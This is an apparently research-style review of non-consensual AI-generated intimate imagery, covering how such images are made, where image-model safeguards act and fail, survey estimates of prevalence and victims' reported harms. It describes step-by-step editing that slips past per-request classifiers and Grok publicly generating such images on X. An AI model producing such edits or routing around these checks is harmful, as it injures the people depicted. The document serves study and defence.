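# Measuring the harms of non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery to inform model safeguards

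## What is non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery?

Non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII) means AI-made or digitally altered nude or sexual images of a real person that somebody makes or shares without that person's consent. Others must be able to recognise the person from the image or from accompanying details such as a name or a link to an account. A sexual image of an invented character is not NSII, however realistic it looks. When the person depicted is under 18, many legal systems also classify the image as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even though it is not a recording of abuse.

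NSII belongs to a wider category, image-based sexual abuse (IBSA), which covers taking, making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images, real or fake, without consent. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, a study of Reddit discussions, list older practices in the same category, including secret filming, passing on a former partner's pictures, blackmail with intimate images, and sexual montages made in ordinary photo software. Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *There is nothing fake about the harm*, interviewed Australian victims and perpetrators using a definition that includes threatening to create an image, so on their account the abuse can start before any image exists. They also note that fabricated images differ most clearly from the rest of IBSA in that no genuine intimate picture of the person need ever have existed, so somebody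 who has never taken or sent one is as exposed as anybody else.

Fake intimate images are much older than AI. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) traces their history from caricatures through darkroom composites to Photoshop. Generative AI made them faster to produce and more realistic, and removed most of the need for skill. Makers of these images also increasingly target people with no public profile, often someone from their own school or workplace.

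### Competing names

Researchers have not settled on a name for this imagery. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro list more than half a dozen, including AI-IBSA, AI-NCII (for "non-consensual intimate imagery") and non-consensual deepfakes, and add their own choice, "synthetic non-consensual explicit imagery". They explain that the terms differ in scope and emphasis. "Explicit" is narrower than "intimate", "AI-generated" emphasizes the method, and some writers keep "pornography" to stress the prurient nature of the material.

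Scholars have largely replaced "revenge porn", the old popular name for sharing real intimate pictures without consent, with "image-based sexual abuse" (IBSA). One problem with the old name is that it implies revenge is always the motive. The motives that Le and Döring collect from earlier research include retaliation, but also jokes, the approval of friends, sexual gratification and power.

"Deepfake pornography" is probably the name most readers know. Le and Döring object that pornography ordinarily means material made by adults who know about the production, agree to take part and get paid, none of which is true of the people in these images. They would rather call it sexual violence, but they keep the term, with "non-consensual" in front, because the law, the research and the public already use it. "Deepfake" on its own also covers much more than sexual abuse, as *Traces of Abuse* (2026),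 a paper on investigations of image-based sexual abuse, points out. It includes faked political speeches, for example.

The choice affects whom a survey counts. A survey about "explicit" images will probably miss people depicted in underwear or in a sexual pose, and one about "AI-generated" images may miss people depicted with older software. NSII includes both groups, but its boundary is less clear because people disagree about what is intimate. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) had three annotators label the same image requests, and the annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or whether it showed a real person.

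### How people make the images

Face replacement puts a real person's face onto somebody else's body, usually that of a performer in existing sexual material. This is the original deepfake technique, and early versions needed many pictures of the target. It also wrongs the person whose body is used. Le and Döring observe that a properly consensual version would require both the performer and the person whose face appears to agree.

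Nudification alters a photograph of a clothed person to make them appear undressed, using a body generated by software. Dedicated websites and apps offer this service, and according to Flynn and colleagues, current tools need one photograph and a few minutes.

Text-to-image generation produces an entirely new picture from a written description. The picture depicts an identifiable person only if the model has some record of what that person looks like, so celebrities are the easiest targets.

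In step-by-step editing, a user uploads a photograph to an ordinary image editor and asks for a series of changes that gradually make it sexual. No single request has to mention nudity. The result may be the same as that of nudification, but the user reaches it through edits to clothing, pose or setting that people also request every day for harmless reasons. Fontana and colleagues found that abuse through a general-purpose assistant often took this form.

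Of the four, step-by-step editing is the hardest for the developer of a general-purpose model to deal with. The operator of a nudification site has no reason to refuse anyone, because the site exists to make abusive images. A general-purpose developer has to decide what to refuse, and editing photographs is now a large part of its product. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), the safety document for an earlier image model, already lists transforming input images among the model's abilities. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), which announces a later model, advertises better preservation of the subjects in a user's photographs and more reliable editing over several turns. Both features help someone restoring a grandparent's portrait, but they also keep a victim recognisable through a long series of edits. A developer can filter explicit pictures out of the training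 data, but it cannot remove the ability to change what a person in a photograph is wearing without losing a good deal of legitimate use.

### From four steps to one

Fontana and colleagues describe four separate steps that, until recently, were needed to make and spread NSII. The perpetrator found a tool (typically a nudification service or a specially adapted model), obtained and uploaded a photograph of the target, generated the image in private, and distributed it elsewhere. Each step required some skill or effort, or carried a risk of exposure. The perpetrator could also reconsider between generating the image and publishing it.

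An image editor built into a social platform removes most of the work of making and sharing non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII). Fontana and colleagues studied Grok, an assistant made by the company xAI, which users of the social network X can call on publicly in the middle of a conversation. The photograph to be edited is often already on X, perhaps in a post by the person it shows, and if not, the user can attach it to the request. Grok replies with a public post, so generating the image also distributes it. In a sample from early 2026, the researchers confirmed NSII in about 3 per cent of the public conversations in which Grok produced an image.

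Because publication happens at the moment of generation, removal after a complaint comes too late to prevent it. But a platform with its own editor holds the source picture, the request, the result and the post, so it can stop the process before anything appears. Under the old sequence, no single company saw the whole process, because the tool's operator did not see where the image went and the site that hosted it had not seen the original photograph.

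### Where a safeguard can act

The earliest opportunity to block a harmful request is before the model generates anything. The simplest check is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into acceptable and unacceptable, applied to the user's words. But the same instruction can be harmless for one photograph and abusive for another, so the words alone are a poor guide to whether an edit is harmful. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, measured how far deployed editors rely on them. They paired 660 images, half of them harmless and half harmful, with nine fixed instructions each, and sent the pairs to four systems. The two with substantial safeguards, 2025 models from Google and OpenAI, blocked 87.1 and 81.6 per cent respectively of instructions with a harmful purpose. When the instruction was neutral and only the picture was harmful, they blocked 24.2 and 22.4 per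 cent.

NSII normally starts from an innocent photograph, so a check on the upload alone has nothing to find, even though sexual pictures were the category in which the systems responded most to the image itself. The useful information comes from combining the image with the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes analyzing the two together to detect malicious edits.

The model itself may also decline a request or produce a harmless version of it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the company ran 3,112 prompts it had written to provoke forbidden images of all kinds, including sexual ones. In the model's standard mode, 22.0 per cent of the resulting images broke the rules. In a slower "thinking" mode, which OpenAI had trained to turn such requests into safe ones, the share was 6.7 per cent.

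The finished image is checked next, before the user sees it. In the same test, the standard mode produced 685 forbidden images. The image check alone would have caught 87.3 per cent of them, the prompt check alone 77.2 per cent, and the two together 96.1 per cent. The remaining 3.9 per cent is slightly more than the 2.9 per cent expected if the two checks failed independently, so some cases seem to be hard for both.

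Recognising a nude picture is easier than telling whether the person in it exists and agreed to it, because the image usually doesn't show either. Fontana and colleagues could not verify who was making requests in their study. Their best evidence was whether users wrote about the person in the photograph as themselves or as someone else, which they call only a proxy for consent. Developers face much the same problem with every request, so a rule that required proof that consent was missing would hardly ever apply.

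Finally, a system can check the whole conversation. This can catch step-by-step editing, where each request may pass inspection even though the sequence undresses somebody. The check would compare the newest image with the original upload and consider all the requests in between, along with any other pictures the user supplied. Fontana and colleagues recommend running it before publication. OpenAI, by contrast, describes a review of past conversations for biological misuse, in which automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns and the company may suspend accounts. A review of that kind can stop a repeat offender, but only after the first images have been made.

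### Two kinds of error

None of these checks is conclusive. A classifier typically produces a score, and someone has to decide which score is high enough to act on. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for outside developers, describes a Google service for finding child abuse material that gives each image a priority for review. A higher priority means that the image is more likely to be abusive.

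Suppose a man uploads a photograph of his family on the beach and asks an image editor to brighten the sky and crop out a stranger. The picture shows a lot of bare skin, and the check estimates a 2 per cent chance that the request is abusive. The system declines requests whose estimated probability of abuse is above a set level, called the refusal threshold. If the threshold is 1 per cent, the system declines the man's legitimate request, which is a false refusal. Raising the threshold to 5 per cent lets his request through, but it also lets through any abusive request that scores 2 per cent, which is a missed abuse. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, and only a better check reduces both.

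Image-editing systems sometimes refuse harmless edits. Yang and colleagues, whose neutral instructions included brightness changes and cropping, report that the Google and OpenAI systems blocked 14.0 and 11.5 per cent of benign edits, respectively. Those figures include requests to blur or hide something in a harmful picture. For harmless pictures alone, the rates calculated from the paper's breakdown are about 11 and 7 per cent. For a separate set of everyday photographs, they were 3.6 and 0.7 per cent. Most of the refusals seem to involve pictures that merely touch on a sensitive theme, which could include a photo of a man on a beach.

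OpenAI reports that its checks failed to block a forbidden image for between 0.52 and 1.04 per cent of its deliberately provocative sexual prompts, depending on the version of Images 2.5. The rate in daily use must be much lower, because ordinary users send such prompts far less often than testers do. But OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports a volume of 4 billion images a week. At that volume, missing abuse in one in a million images would let through 4,000 abusive images a week, while a false refusal rate of 1 per cent would turn away about 40 million legitimate requests.

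Which of those outcomes is worse depends partly on what a legitimate user loses when refused and partly on severity, meaning how badly an abusive image would harm the person depicted, as distinct from how likely it is to be made. Neither is a property of the classifier. The more severe the harm, the lower the probability of abuse that should justify a refusal, and this relation can be written as a formula. Developers already reason this way to some extent. OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card describes stringent moderation thresholds for content involving minors, along with restrictions on uploading pictures that show a photorealistic person, for the launch of its video generator. A mistake matters more when the person in the picture is a child, even though the classifier's confidence is no higher.

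## How many people has it happened to?

Estimates of the share of people who have appeared in NSII range from about 1 per cent to more than 36 per cent. Most of that spread probably comes from differences in how researchers recruited respondents and what they asked.

The two main figures for adults come from a team at Google and RMIT University. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1.2 per cent of adults in ten countries knew of deepfake pornography of themselves. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) puts the figure for digitally altered sexual images at 8.0 per cent of adults.

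The figures for teenagers vary more. In *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey by the American child-safety charity Thorn, 6 per cent of respondents aged 13 to 20 reported that somebody had made such images of them. Steel's *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026) reports 36.3 per cent among Americans aged 13 to 17. In *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of the same age group by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's media use, 11 per cent of those who had seen AI-generated sexual content had seen some that showed themselves. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reports that it happened to 1.2 million children in 11 countries in a single year.

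| Survey | People | Date | Sampling | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues, 2025 paper | 16,693 adults in 10 countries | May–June 2023 | YouGov panel, quotas and weights | Since age 18, somebody made an image with their face or body digitally altered to look nude or sexual | 8.0% |
| Umbach and colleagues, 2024 paper | The same people | The same | The same | Follow-up: the altered content was a video, and the video was a deepfake | 1.2% |
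| Thorn | 1,200 Americans aged 13–20 | September–October 2024 | Online survey | Somebody made "deepfake nudes" of them | 6% |
| Steel | 557 Americans aged 13–17 | January 2025 | Online panel, quotas | Somebody made a naked AI image of them without permission | 36.3% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,314 Americans aged 13–17 | November–December 2025 | Opt-in online panels, quotas and weights | They had seen AI-generated sexual content featuring themselves | 11% of the 586 who had seen any; about 5% of everybody |
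| UNICEF | About 1,000 internet users aged 12–17 in each of 11 countries | Published February 2026 | National household surveys | In the past year, somebody turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes | Up to 4% in some countries; 1.2 million children in total |

### Two adult figures from one survey

Both adult figures come from a single survey by the polling company YouGov. The two papers report the same sample size, average age and median completion time (18.2 minutes). So the gap between 1.2 and 8.0 per cent can't be due to growth over time or a different mix of people.

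The 1.2 per cent figure comes from follow-up questions, not from asking everybody the same question in different words. The researchers first asked all respondents about digitally altered images. They then asked people who reported one whether the content was a video and, if it was, whether the video was a deepfake. The 1.2 per cent are those who said yes every time, about one in seven of the people who had reported an altered image. The others had reported still pictures or videos they did not think were deepfakes, or they were unsure or preferred not to answer.

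Leaving out still pictures matters a great deal because they are what nudification services and photo editors typically produce. The restriction is also easy to overlook. In their 2025 paper, Umbach and colleagues describe the earlier result as covering deepfake "nude or sexual images" and do not mention video. Wording probably has some effect at the last step, since victims often cannot tell what software made a clip. Umbach and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted by excluding people who were unsure or mistaken about this.

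NSII includes still pictures and pictures made with older software, so 8.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 7.3 to 8.7) is the better figure for it. This figure doesn't measure the effect of AI, though, because a respondent aged 50 could be reporting a crude montage from the 1990s.

A 2019 survey, done before today's image generators existed, supports this caution. A team led by Asher Flynn surveyed 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. According to the summary in *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), 11.3 per cent said somebody had made deepfake or digitally altered images of them, and 14.1 per cent said somebody had made, distributed or threatened to distribute such images. Excluding people over 64 probably raised both figures, because young adults report image-based sexual abuse much more often. In the YouGov survey, about a third of people under 35 reported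 some form of it, involving real or fake images, compared with about 13 per cent of people aged 50 or over.

### How 9,098 families became 557 answers

Steel's figure is six times Thorn's, although the two surveys took place in the same country less than four months apart. For Steel's survey, the company Qualtrics, which rewards its panel members with gift cards, airline miles and the like, showed a consent form to 9,098 parents. Of these, 967 let their child take part, and 936 of those children agreed. Then 115 failed to finish or failed the checks for careless and automated answers, and another 264 gave an age outside 13 to 17. That left 557 teenagers, equal to 6 per cent of the number of parents shown the form. Of these teenagers, 202 reported that somebody had made a sexual AI image of them without their permission.

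Steel calls the survey nationally representative in the abstract, but the methods section describes a "non-probability quota-based methodology", in which a survey company fills a set number of places for each demographic group. Such a sample can resemble the country in, say, gender and region, but the teenagers in it may not be typical of their groups. Here, parents could read the whole questionnaire before deciding whether to let their child take part. A parent whose child had been through something like this might have been more willing than most to agree, and a parent who found the subject unsuitable would have refused. Steel lists this among the limitations.

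The 557 answers can establish little on their own, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that each of the 9,098 parents stands for one teenager and that all 202 reports are true. The rate would be 2.2 per cent if none of the teenagers who did not answer had been depicted, and 96 per cent if all of them had. The usual margin of error for a random sample of 557, about 4 percentage points either way, includes none of this uncertainty.

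The 264 exclusions are also worrying because more than a quarter of the people who started a survey meant for 13- to 17-year-olds gave an age outside that range. Some may have been parents answering for their child, or panel members who wanted the reward. Steel was right to remove them, but anyone who falsely entered an eligible age would still be in the data.

### What the 11 per cent measures

The 11 per cent in Common Sense Media's survey applies only to the 586 teenagers who had seen sexual content they believed was AI-generated. Eleven per cent of that group is about 64 people, or 4.9 per cent of all 1,314 respondents.

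Even this is not quite a count of victims, because the question covered only what teenagers had seen, not who had made it or whether they had agreed to it. Common Sense Media reports that 11 per cent of boys and 4 per cent of girls had created AI-generated sexual content, and that 24 per cent of those boys and 17 per cent of those girls had made it of themselves. That is roughly 21 people, or 1.6 per cent of the sample. If all of them were among the 64, and nobody else had made images of them, the share depicted by others falls to about 3.3 per cent.

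The definition also included pictures of people in revealing clothing, which raises the result. But the result leaves out people who hadn't seen the fake picture of themselves, such as a girl who had only heard that one was going round her school, so it is also missing some cases. A range of 3 to 5 per cent seems a fair estimate.

Common Sense Media also recruited from opt-in panels and needed parents' consent, so its sample has some of the same weaknesses as Steel's. It weighted the answers to match census figures for age, gender, race and location, which corrects only for those characteristics. Its stated margin of error, 2.7 percentage points, doesn't account for bias from who chose to join a panel or take part.

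### Why the surveys disagree about creators

The surveys differ even more on how many teenagers make sexual AI images. The figure is 55.3 per cent in Steel and 8 per cent in Common Sense Media. If a flaw in one of the surveys caused this gap, it may also have distorted the figures for victims.

Steel's results section describes the 55.3 per cent as the share of American teenagers who had used a nudification tool on a picture of themselves, although readers of the abstract could easily think it meant pictures of other people. This makes the figure less alarming but doesn't explain why it is so much higher than Common Sense Media's 8 per cent, which already includes images of oneself, along with images of classmates, celebrities and fictional characters. The gap is much wider for images of oneself alone, at 55 per cent against about 1.6 per cent.

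Differences in definition don't explain the gap either. Steel asked about naked images, while Common Sense Media also counted suggestive ones, which should have raised its figure. Its survey also took place ten months later, so growing use of the tools should have raised the figure further. The format of the questions may account for some of the gap. Steel asked about a series of specific activities, with five possible answers for each, from never to regularly, and "once or twice" as the mildest admission. Common Sense Media asked one general question about whether the teenager or anybody they knew had created such content. People tend to recall and admit more when a survey lists specific activities, but this effect is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

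Self-selection would have to be extreme. If 8 per cent of the teenagers in all 9,098 families had made such images, 308 of those roughly 728 teenagers would have ended up among Steel's 557 respondents. Teenagers who had made these images would have been about 14 times as likely to be in the final sample as those who had not. A difference that large is hard to believe, because the parents decided first and many of them would not have known what their child had done.

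Careless answers can greatly inflate a survey's estimate when the true rate is low. Four of the five options on Steel's scale count the respondent as a creator, so someone who clicks at random is counted as one 80 per cent of the time. If the true rate were 8 per cent and one respondent in ten clicked at random, the survey would show 15 per cent. For it to show 55 per cent, about two-thirds of the sample would have to answer at random. That is implausible after the attention and speed checks, but some respondents may have exaggerated as a joke or agreed with everything, and it would take fewer of them to reach 55 per cent.

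Several of Steel's other results are also hard to reconcile with honest answers from typical teenagers. Steel cites a meta-analysis in which 14.8 per cent of young people had sent sexual images of themselves, and Thorn found that 13 per cent of teenagers had shared such images. It would be odd if several times as many had made AI nudes of themselves, especially as only 31 per cent of the teenagers in Thorn's survey had heard the term "deepfake nudes". Steel found no significant difference on any activity between 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, or between teenagers who answered alone and the 20 per cent who had a parent with them. One would expect teenagers to be less willing to admit to this with a parent present. These results are reasons to doubt the answers, but they don't prove the answers were false, because a survey of 557 people with a strict test of significance could have missed moderate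 differences.

The most likely explanation is a combination of an unusual sample of families, a format that made it easy to say yes, and some false answers. All three could also have raised the 36.3 per cent figure for victims. Until a survey with better sampling finds something similar, that figure should not be used as a national rate.

### How UNICEF reached 1.2 million

UNICEF's surveys have the best sampling of the group. UNICEF and the research company Ipsos surveyed households rather than people who had signed up to answer questions online. The sample design covered at least 91 per cent of each country, and interviewers questioned about 1,000 internet-using children and 1,000 parents or carers in each.

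UNICEF's figure of 1.2 million children is a projection from a survey of about 11,000, though UNICEF writes that the 1.2 million "disclosed" the abuse. For each country, the researchers took the share of surveyed children who reported the abuse and scaled it up using the country's child population and an estimate of how many children use the internet. In an imaginary country with 10 million children aged 12 to 17, 80 per cent of them online, a rate of 2 per cent would add 160,000 to the total.

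The highest national rates were about 1 in 25, which would be about 40 children in a sample of 1,000. Chance alone could move such a rate by more than a percentage point in either direction. Where the rate is 1 per cent, the estimated national total depends on about ten children in such a sample, and in a populous country a few more or fewer would change it by tens of thousands.

A later figure from the same research project is hard to reconcile with this one. UNICEF's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) draws on surveys of about 21,000 children in 21 countries, and according to The Next Web's *UNICEF study finds 60% of online child sexual abuse happens on social*, 1.1 million children reported AI-generated imagery of themselves. A total for 21 countries would be expected to exceed a total for 11. The two figures may come from different survey questions, or the 1.1 million may cover only some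 of the 21 countries. Given this discrepancy, the total can't be stated more precisely than "about a million".

UNICEF asked about a single year, whereas the American surveys asked whether it had ever happened. A rate of 4 per cent in one year could therefore mean a higher lifetime rate than Thorn's 6 per cent. But 4 per cent was the highest rate UNICEF found anywhere.

### Why men report it more often

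Studies of the images themselves strongly support the common view that NSII mostly happens to women, but in two surveys men and boys reported it more often than women and girls. Flynn and colleagues cite estimates that women make up about 99 per cent of the people depicted in pornographic deepfake videos. In the YouGov survey, however, 9.4 per cent of men and 6.6 per cent of women reported that somebody had made an altered sexual image of them. For deepfake videos the figures were 1.6 and 0.7 per cent. Common Sense Media found that, among young people who had seen AI sexual content, 13 per cent of boys and 8 per cent of girls had seen it of themselves. In Thorn's survey the rate was highest, at 10 per cent, among both younger teenage boys and young adult women.

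The two kinds of study give different results partly because a content study counts images that anybody can find, while a survey counts people. Suppose a website hosts 1,000 fake videos of 20 actresses, while 50 men each receive one fake picture of themselves from a blackmailer. The content study would find only women, and a survey that reached all 70 people would find mostly men. Real websites are close to this example. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a study in which female entertainers were the targets of 99 per cent of the deepfakes on dedicated pornography sites. Umbach and colleagues point out that famous women are probably less likely than other people to take part in surveys, and that images used for blackmail may never appear online.

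Blackmail also guarantees that the victim knows about the image. Umbach and colleagues mention earlier research in which men reported more sexual extortion than heterosexual women did. In their own data, 1.6 per cent of men and 0.8 per cent of women reported threats to share a deepfake video, but the difference between men and women in reports of actual sharing was not statistically significant.

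Women may be less likely than men to find out that they have been depicted. Umbach and colleagues suggest that men sometimes share intimate images of women privately, to bond with other men or to show off, without the women ever hearing of it. Nobody knows how much awareness differs between the sexes, but if depicted women are less than 70 per cent as likely as depicted men to find out, then more women than men have been depicted, the reverse of the survey's result.

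The survey also used neutral wording to include incidents that respondents did not consider abusive. One Australian man described his experience of image-based abuse as army friends "having a laugh". If men answer carelessly more often than women, that could also add to the gap. These explanations don't make the men's reports false. But even if equal numbers of men and women reported abuse, that would not mean they were harmed equally, and the women in this survey reported more harm from image-based abuse than the men did.

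### A defensible range

By mid-2023, an estimated 7 to 9 per cent of adults in the ten countries YouGov surveyed knew that somebody had made an altered sexual image of them without permission. The share involving AI is uncertain. It was at least about 1 per cent if people correctly identified deepfake videos, and could have been several times that with still pictures included.

A reasonable range for American teenagers in late 2024 and 2025 is 3 to 7 per cent. The lower end comes from Common Sense Media's figure, excluding self-made images, and the upper end from Thorn's 6 per cent plus an allowance for sampling error.

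Both ranges leave out victims who don't know. Of the 24 people in Thorn's survey who admitted making deepfake nudes of someone else, 27 per cent had never shown them to anyone. Both ranges also rely on 2023 figures, which are probably out of date. British children made 420 reports to a removal service about sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Reports can rise because more children have heard of the service, so this doesn't show that the abuse itself has doubled.

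A better survey would draw people at random from a list of households and would not announce its subject in the invitation. UNICEF's surveys come closest to this kind of sampling. Umbach and colleagues propose adding questions to large, regular crime surveys, such as the National Crime Victimization Survey in the United States, which would reduce self-selection and show change over time. The questions should distinguish images made by others from images people made of themselves, still images from video, and incidents in the past year from earlier ones. They should also ask how people found out, because receiving a threat is different from hearing a rumour. Listing a nonexistent app among the answers would help estimate how many respondents tick boxes at random.

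A developer has to use its own traffic to estimate the base rate, meaning the share of requests to its image editor that are abusive. Even a perfect survey of this kind would not provide that rate, because one user may make hundreds of images of the same woman and another may make one image of every girl in his class.

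## What harm does it do to adults, and does it matter that the image is fake?

Adults who learn that somebody has made or threatened to make NSII of them report anxiety, shame, lasting worry about their reputation and fear for their safety. Some people who have experienced image-based sexual abuse (IBSA) say it did not affect them. Most of what researchers know about fakes comes from small interview studies, because the large surveys of harm combine fakes with real images. The evidence does not show whether fakes generally do less harm than real images or just as much.

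### Interviews with 15 victims

The most detailed accounts come from Australia, where Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 victims and 10 perpetrators over Zoom in June 2024. The victims were 11 women and four men, aged 18 to 49, and the interviews lasted 48 minutes on average. The researchers labelled transcript passages by topic and grouped the labels into themes. This method can show what forms the harm takes, but not how common each form is among victims in general.

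*Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same interviews, reports that nine of the 15 victims said somebody had created an image of them, and eight said somebody had shared one. Eight reported threats to create an image, and seven reported threats to share one. For some of the 15, there may never have been an image. One woman, whom the researchers call Zara, said that after she turned a friend down, he threatened to make naked pictures of her and send them to people.

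Anxiety was common in the accounts, whether or not a picture had circulated. Zara attributed hers to the constant possibility that something would get out. Stella described depression, shame and very heavy drinking after her former partner sent her fake images of herself. She also felt partly responsible for what he had done. Ashanti said she lost self-worth and that having to involve her parents strained her family relationships.

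Several women worried about their jobs. Somebody opened an account in Taylor's name on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content, and filled it with fake images. One of her managers followed the account, and when she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was her side job. Ashanti worried about a prospective employer's background check, and about somebody finding the image in 20 years. Kim, who worked with children in a small community, feared that a complaint about her could affect her work.

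The victims could not find out where the images had gone or confirm that every copy had disappeared. Kim said that not knowing hurt as much as the image itself. She gave up social media and became anxious about being in a room with other people. Stella now shares photographs mostly with close friends and family. Paige said she wondered why a partner would want a picture of her.

Some victims also feared physical attack. Ashanti thought that men who believed the pictures might assume she was sexually available and pursue her. Kim received threats to come to her workplace, to have her beaten up and to kill her mother. Flynn and colleagues interpret this kind of fear as continuous traumatic stress, a concept developed for people living with political violence. Unlike in post-traumatic stress, the danger has not passed, so staying on guard is a reasonable response.

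These accounts show that the harm can be serious, but not how serious it usually is. A recruitment company found the participants through its database, and 25 of the 33 people who qualified took part. Those worst affected may have declined to talk about it, as Flynn and colleagues acknowledge, while people who were not much bothered by the incident may not have thought of themselves as victims. The researchers spoke to each person only once, so they could not observe how long the effects last. Although four of the victims were men, the 2026 paper quotes only women on the harm.

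The effect of the image is also hard to separate from that of everything else the perpetrator did. Stella was leaving her partner at the time, and she described the images as part of his effort to control her. The threats Kim received would have frightened anybody, even without an image.

There is even less evidence on suicidal thoughts. Flynn and colleagues list them among the harms that fakes share with other IBSA, but none of the victims they quote mentions any, so they seem to have drawn this from earlier research. At least one public account does involve a fake. Stall's law journal article on deepfake pornography quotes Breeze Liu, who no longer wanted to live after a friend found her face on pornographic images.

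### How often victims report harm

The best figures come from the ten-country YouGov survey that also produced the 8.0 per cent prevalence estimate. Umbach and colleagues asked the 3,189 respondents who had experienced IBSA how their most significant experience had affected them. Of these, 61.4 per cent reported at least one harm. The most common was harm to mental health, which 33.4 per cent reported.

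Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to name harm to their mental health (95 per cent confidence interval 1.40 to 2.04). Men and women had experienced IBSA at about the same rate, so this implies that roughly 42 per cent of female victims and 25 per cent of male victims named this harm. Women were also twice as likely to report that the perpetrator had abused them in other ways, which may account for part of the difference.

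These figures cover all forms of IBSA, and the paper's main text gives no separate results on harm from fabricated images. The overall figures can't substitute for those results. About 35 per cent of the victims had experienced the creation of an altered image (8.0 out of 22.6 per cent of respondents). The total of 61.4 per cent would be possible if none of them had named a harm and 95 per cent of the other victims had, or if all of them had named one. Neither extreme is likely, but the total doesn't rule them out.

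A breakdown might not have settled the matter, because about three in five victims had experienced more than one form of IBSA. If a woman's former partner shared a real photograph of her and also made a fake one, she may not be able to say which caused her depression.

### Victims who report no harm

The remaining 38.6 per cent of victims did not select a listed harm, but some of them may have had one. The questionnaire had no "no impact" option, so respondents had to choose "other" and write that answer in. The researchers coded 274 of these written answers, and 74 per cent of them (about 203, or about 6 per cent of all victims) reported no effect. The true share who felt no effect is probably between 6 and 39 per cent, since some of the rest preferred not to answer or described a harm in their own words.

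Respondents most commonly reported annoyance and anger, but some, more often men, were fine with what had happened or found it funny, sexy or flattering. In an earlier survey by Henry and others in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, summarised by Umbach and colleagues, 372 of 957 victims (38.9 per cent) reported neutral or positive feelings about their most significant experience. That survey's prevalence results covered taking, sharing and threatening to share images, so the figure is weak evidence about fakes in particular.

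There is no good reason to disbelieve most people who report no harm. In their 2025 paper, Flynn and colleagues suggest that some victims play down the harm to cope. Ashanti, for example, stressed that nobody had harmed her physically, although she had also described anxiety and a loss of self-worth. But IBSA probably ranges from incidents that people soon forget to ones that change how they live for years, and the Australian interviews probably attracted people who had experienced more serious abuse.

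Döring and Le (2026) attribute the greater harm to women to sexual double standards. People tend to judge a woman more harshly than a man for appearing in a sexual picture, so even a fabricated one can ruin her reputation or silence her. Journalists, activists and politicians are particularly exposed. Döring and Le's claim that male targets face nothing equivalent goes too far. Two of the male perpetrators in the Australian interviews had made sexual images of male friends that played on homosexuality, one of them because the group already teased the friend for seeming gay. In the YouGov survey, 19.7 per cent of LGBTQ+ victims reported effects on their physical health, compared with 11.7 per cent of other victims.

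### What is specific to a fake

Research on IBSA in general, most of it about real images, has found much the same harms as the Australian victims described. Fontana and colleagues cite McGlynn and others, who interviewed 75 people and documented broken social ties, isolation and a sense of existential threat. *Psychological Violence in Image-Based Sexual Abuse (IBSA)*, a review of 17 articles, includes a study in which 16 women whose intimate images had been shared reported anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts.

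Flynn and colleagues also list seven features that set fakes apart. Most, such as the low cost of the tools, concern how people make, spread or block the images, but some change what the victim goes through.

A fake needs no intimate original, which makes the threat harder to end. If a former partner holds a real photograph, the victim is safe once every copy is deleted. Deleting every copy of a fake achieves less, because anyone can make another from an ordinary picture.

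Another harm is the authenticity burden, the strain of having to prove that an image is fake. Flynn and colleagues describe it as one of the main harms specific to fakes. Emilia said that sorting out what had happened was emotionally hard because nobody knew the photo of her was fake. Stella did not want to have to convince a male police officer that the woman in the images was somebody else. Talia and Zara could not see how anyone would prove that an image was fake.

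Much of this evidence concerns disbelief that victims expected rather than experienced. Stella was imagining her conversation with the officer, and the quotations from Zara mention only a threat. Three of the victims did try to report the abuse, and they complained that the police did nothing, not that the police thought the images were real. Kim was advised to change her phone number, and Talia was advised to delete the photo. Expecting disbelief can still do harm if it stops people from asking for help.

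A perpetrator can also use the resemblance against the victim directly. Stella's former partner sent her the images, insisted that they showed her, and said nobody else would know whether they did. Flynn and colleagues call this gaslighting, which means manipulating somebody into doubting their own perceptions. Stella said she knew the images weren't of her, but she now had to argue about it and had no obvious way to convince anybody else. This is a single case, so it can't show how common the tactic is.

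Flynn and colleagues compared the 15 victims they interviewed with published research on IBSA. Their comparison between fakes and real images is weaker because they did not also interview people whose real images had been shared. The 2025 paper also reports more strangers and friends among the perpetrators, and fewer partners and former partners, than an earlier study of IBSA found. Some apparent differences in harm could therefore be due to who the perpetrators were.

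### Does a fake harm less?

According to Flynn and colleagues' 2025 paper, the idea that fakes do less harm was the justification for leaving them out of the law on intimate images in England and Wales before new legislation in 2023.

There is a reasonable case that a fake does less harm than a real photograph. Unlike a real photograph, a fake reveals nothing true about the victim's body or private life, and the victim can honestly deny that it is real. Friends who believe the denial have no reason to think differently of them.

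This case gets little support from the YouGov respondents who said they had come to no harm because nobody had shared the image. They were protected by the image staying private, not by its being fake. One of them, a Dutch woman, was talking about presumably real footage that a man had kept to himself.

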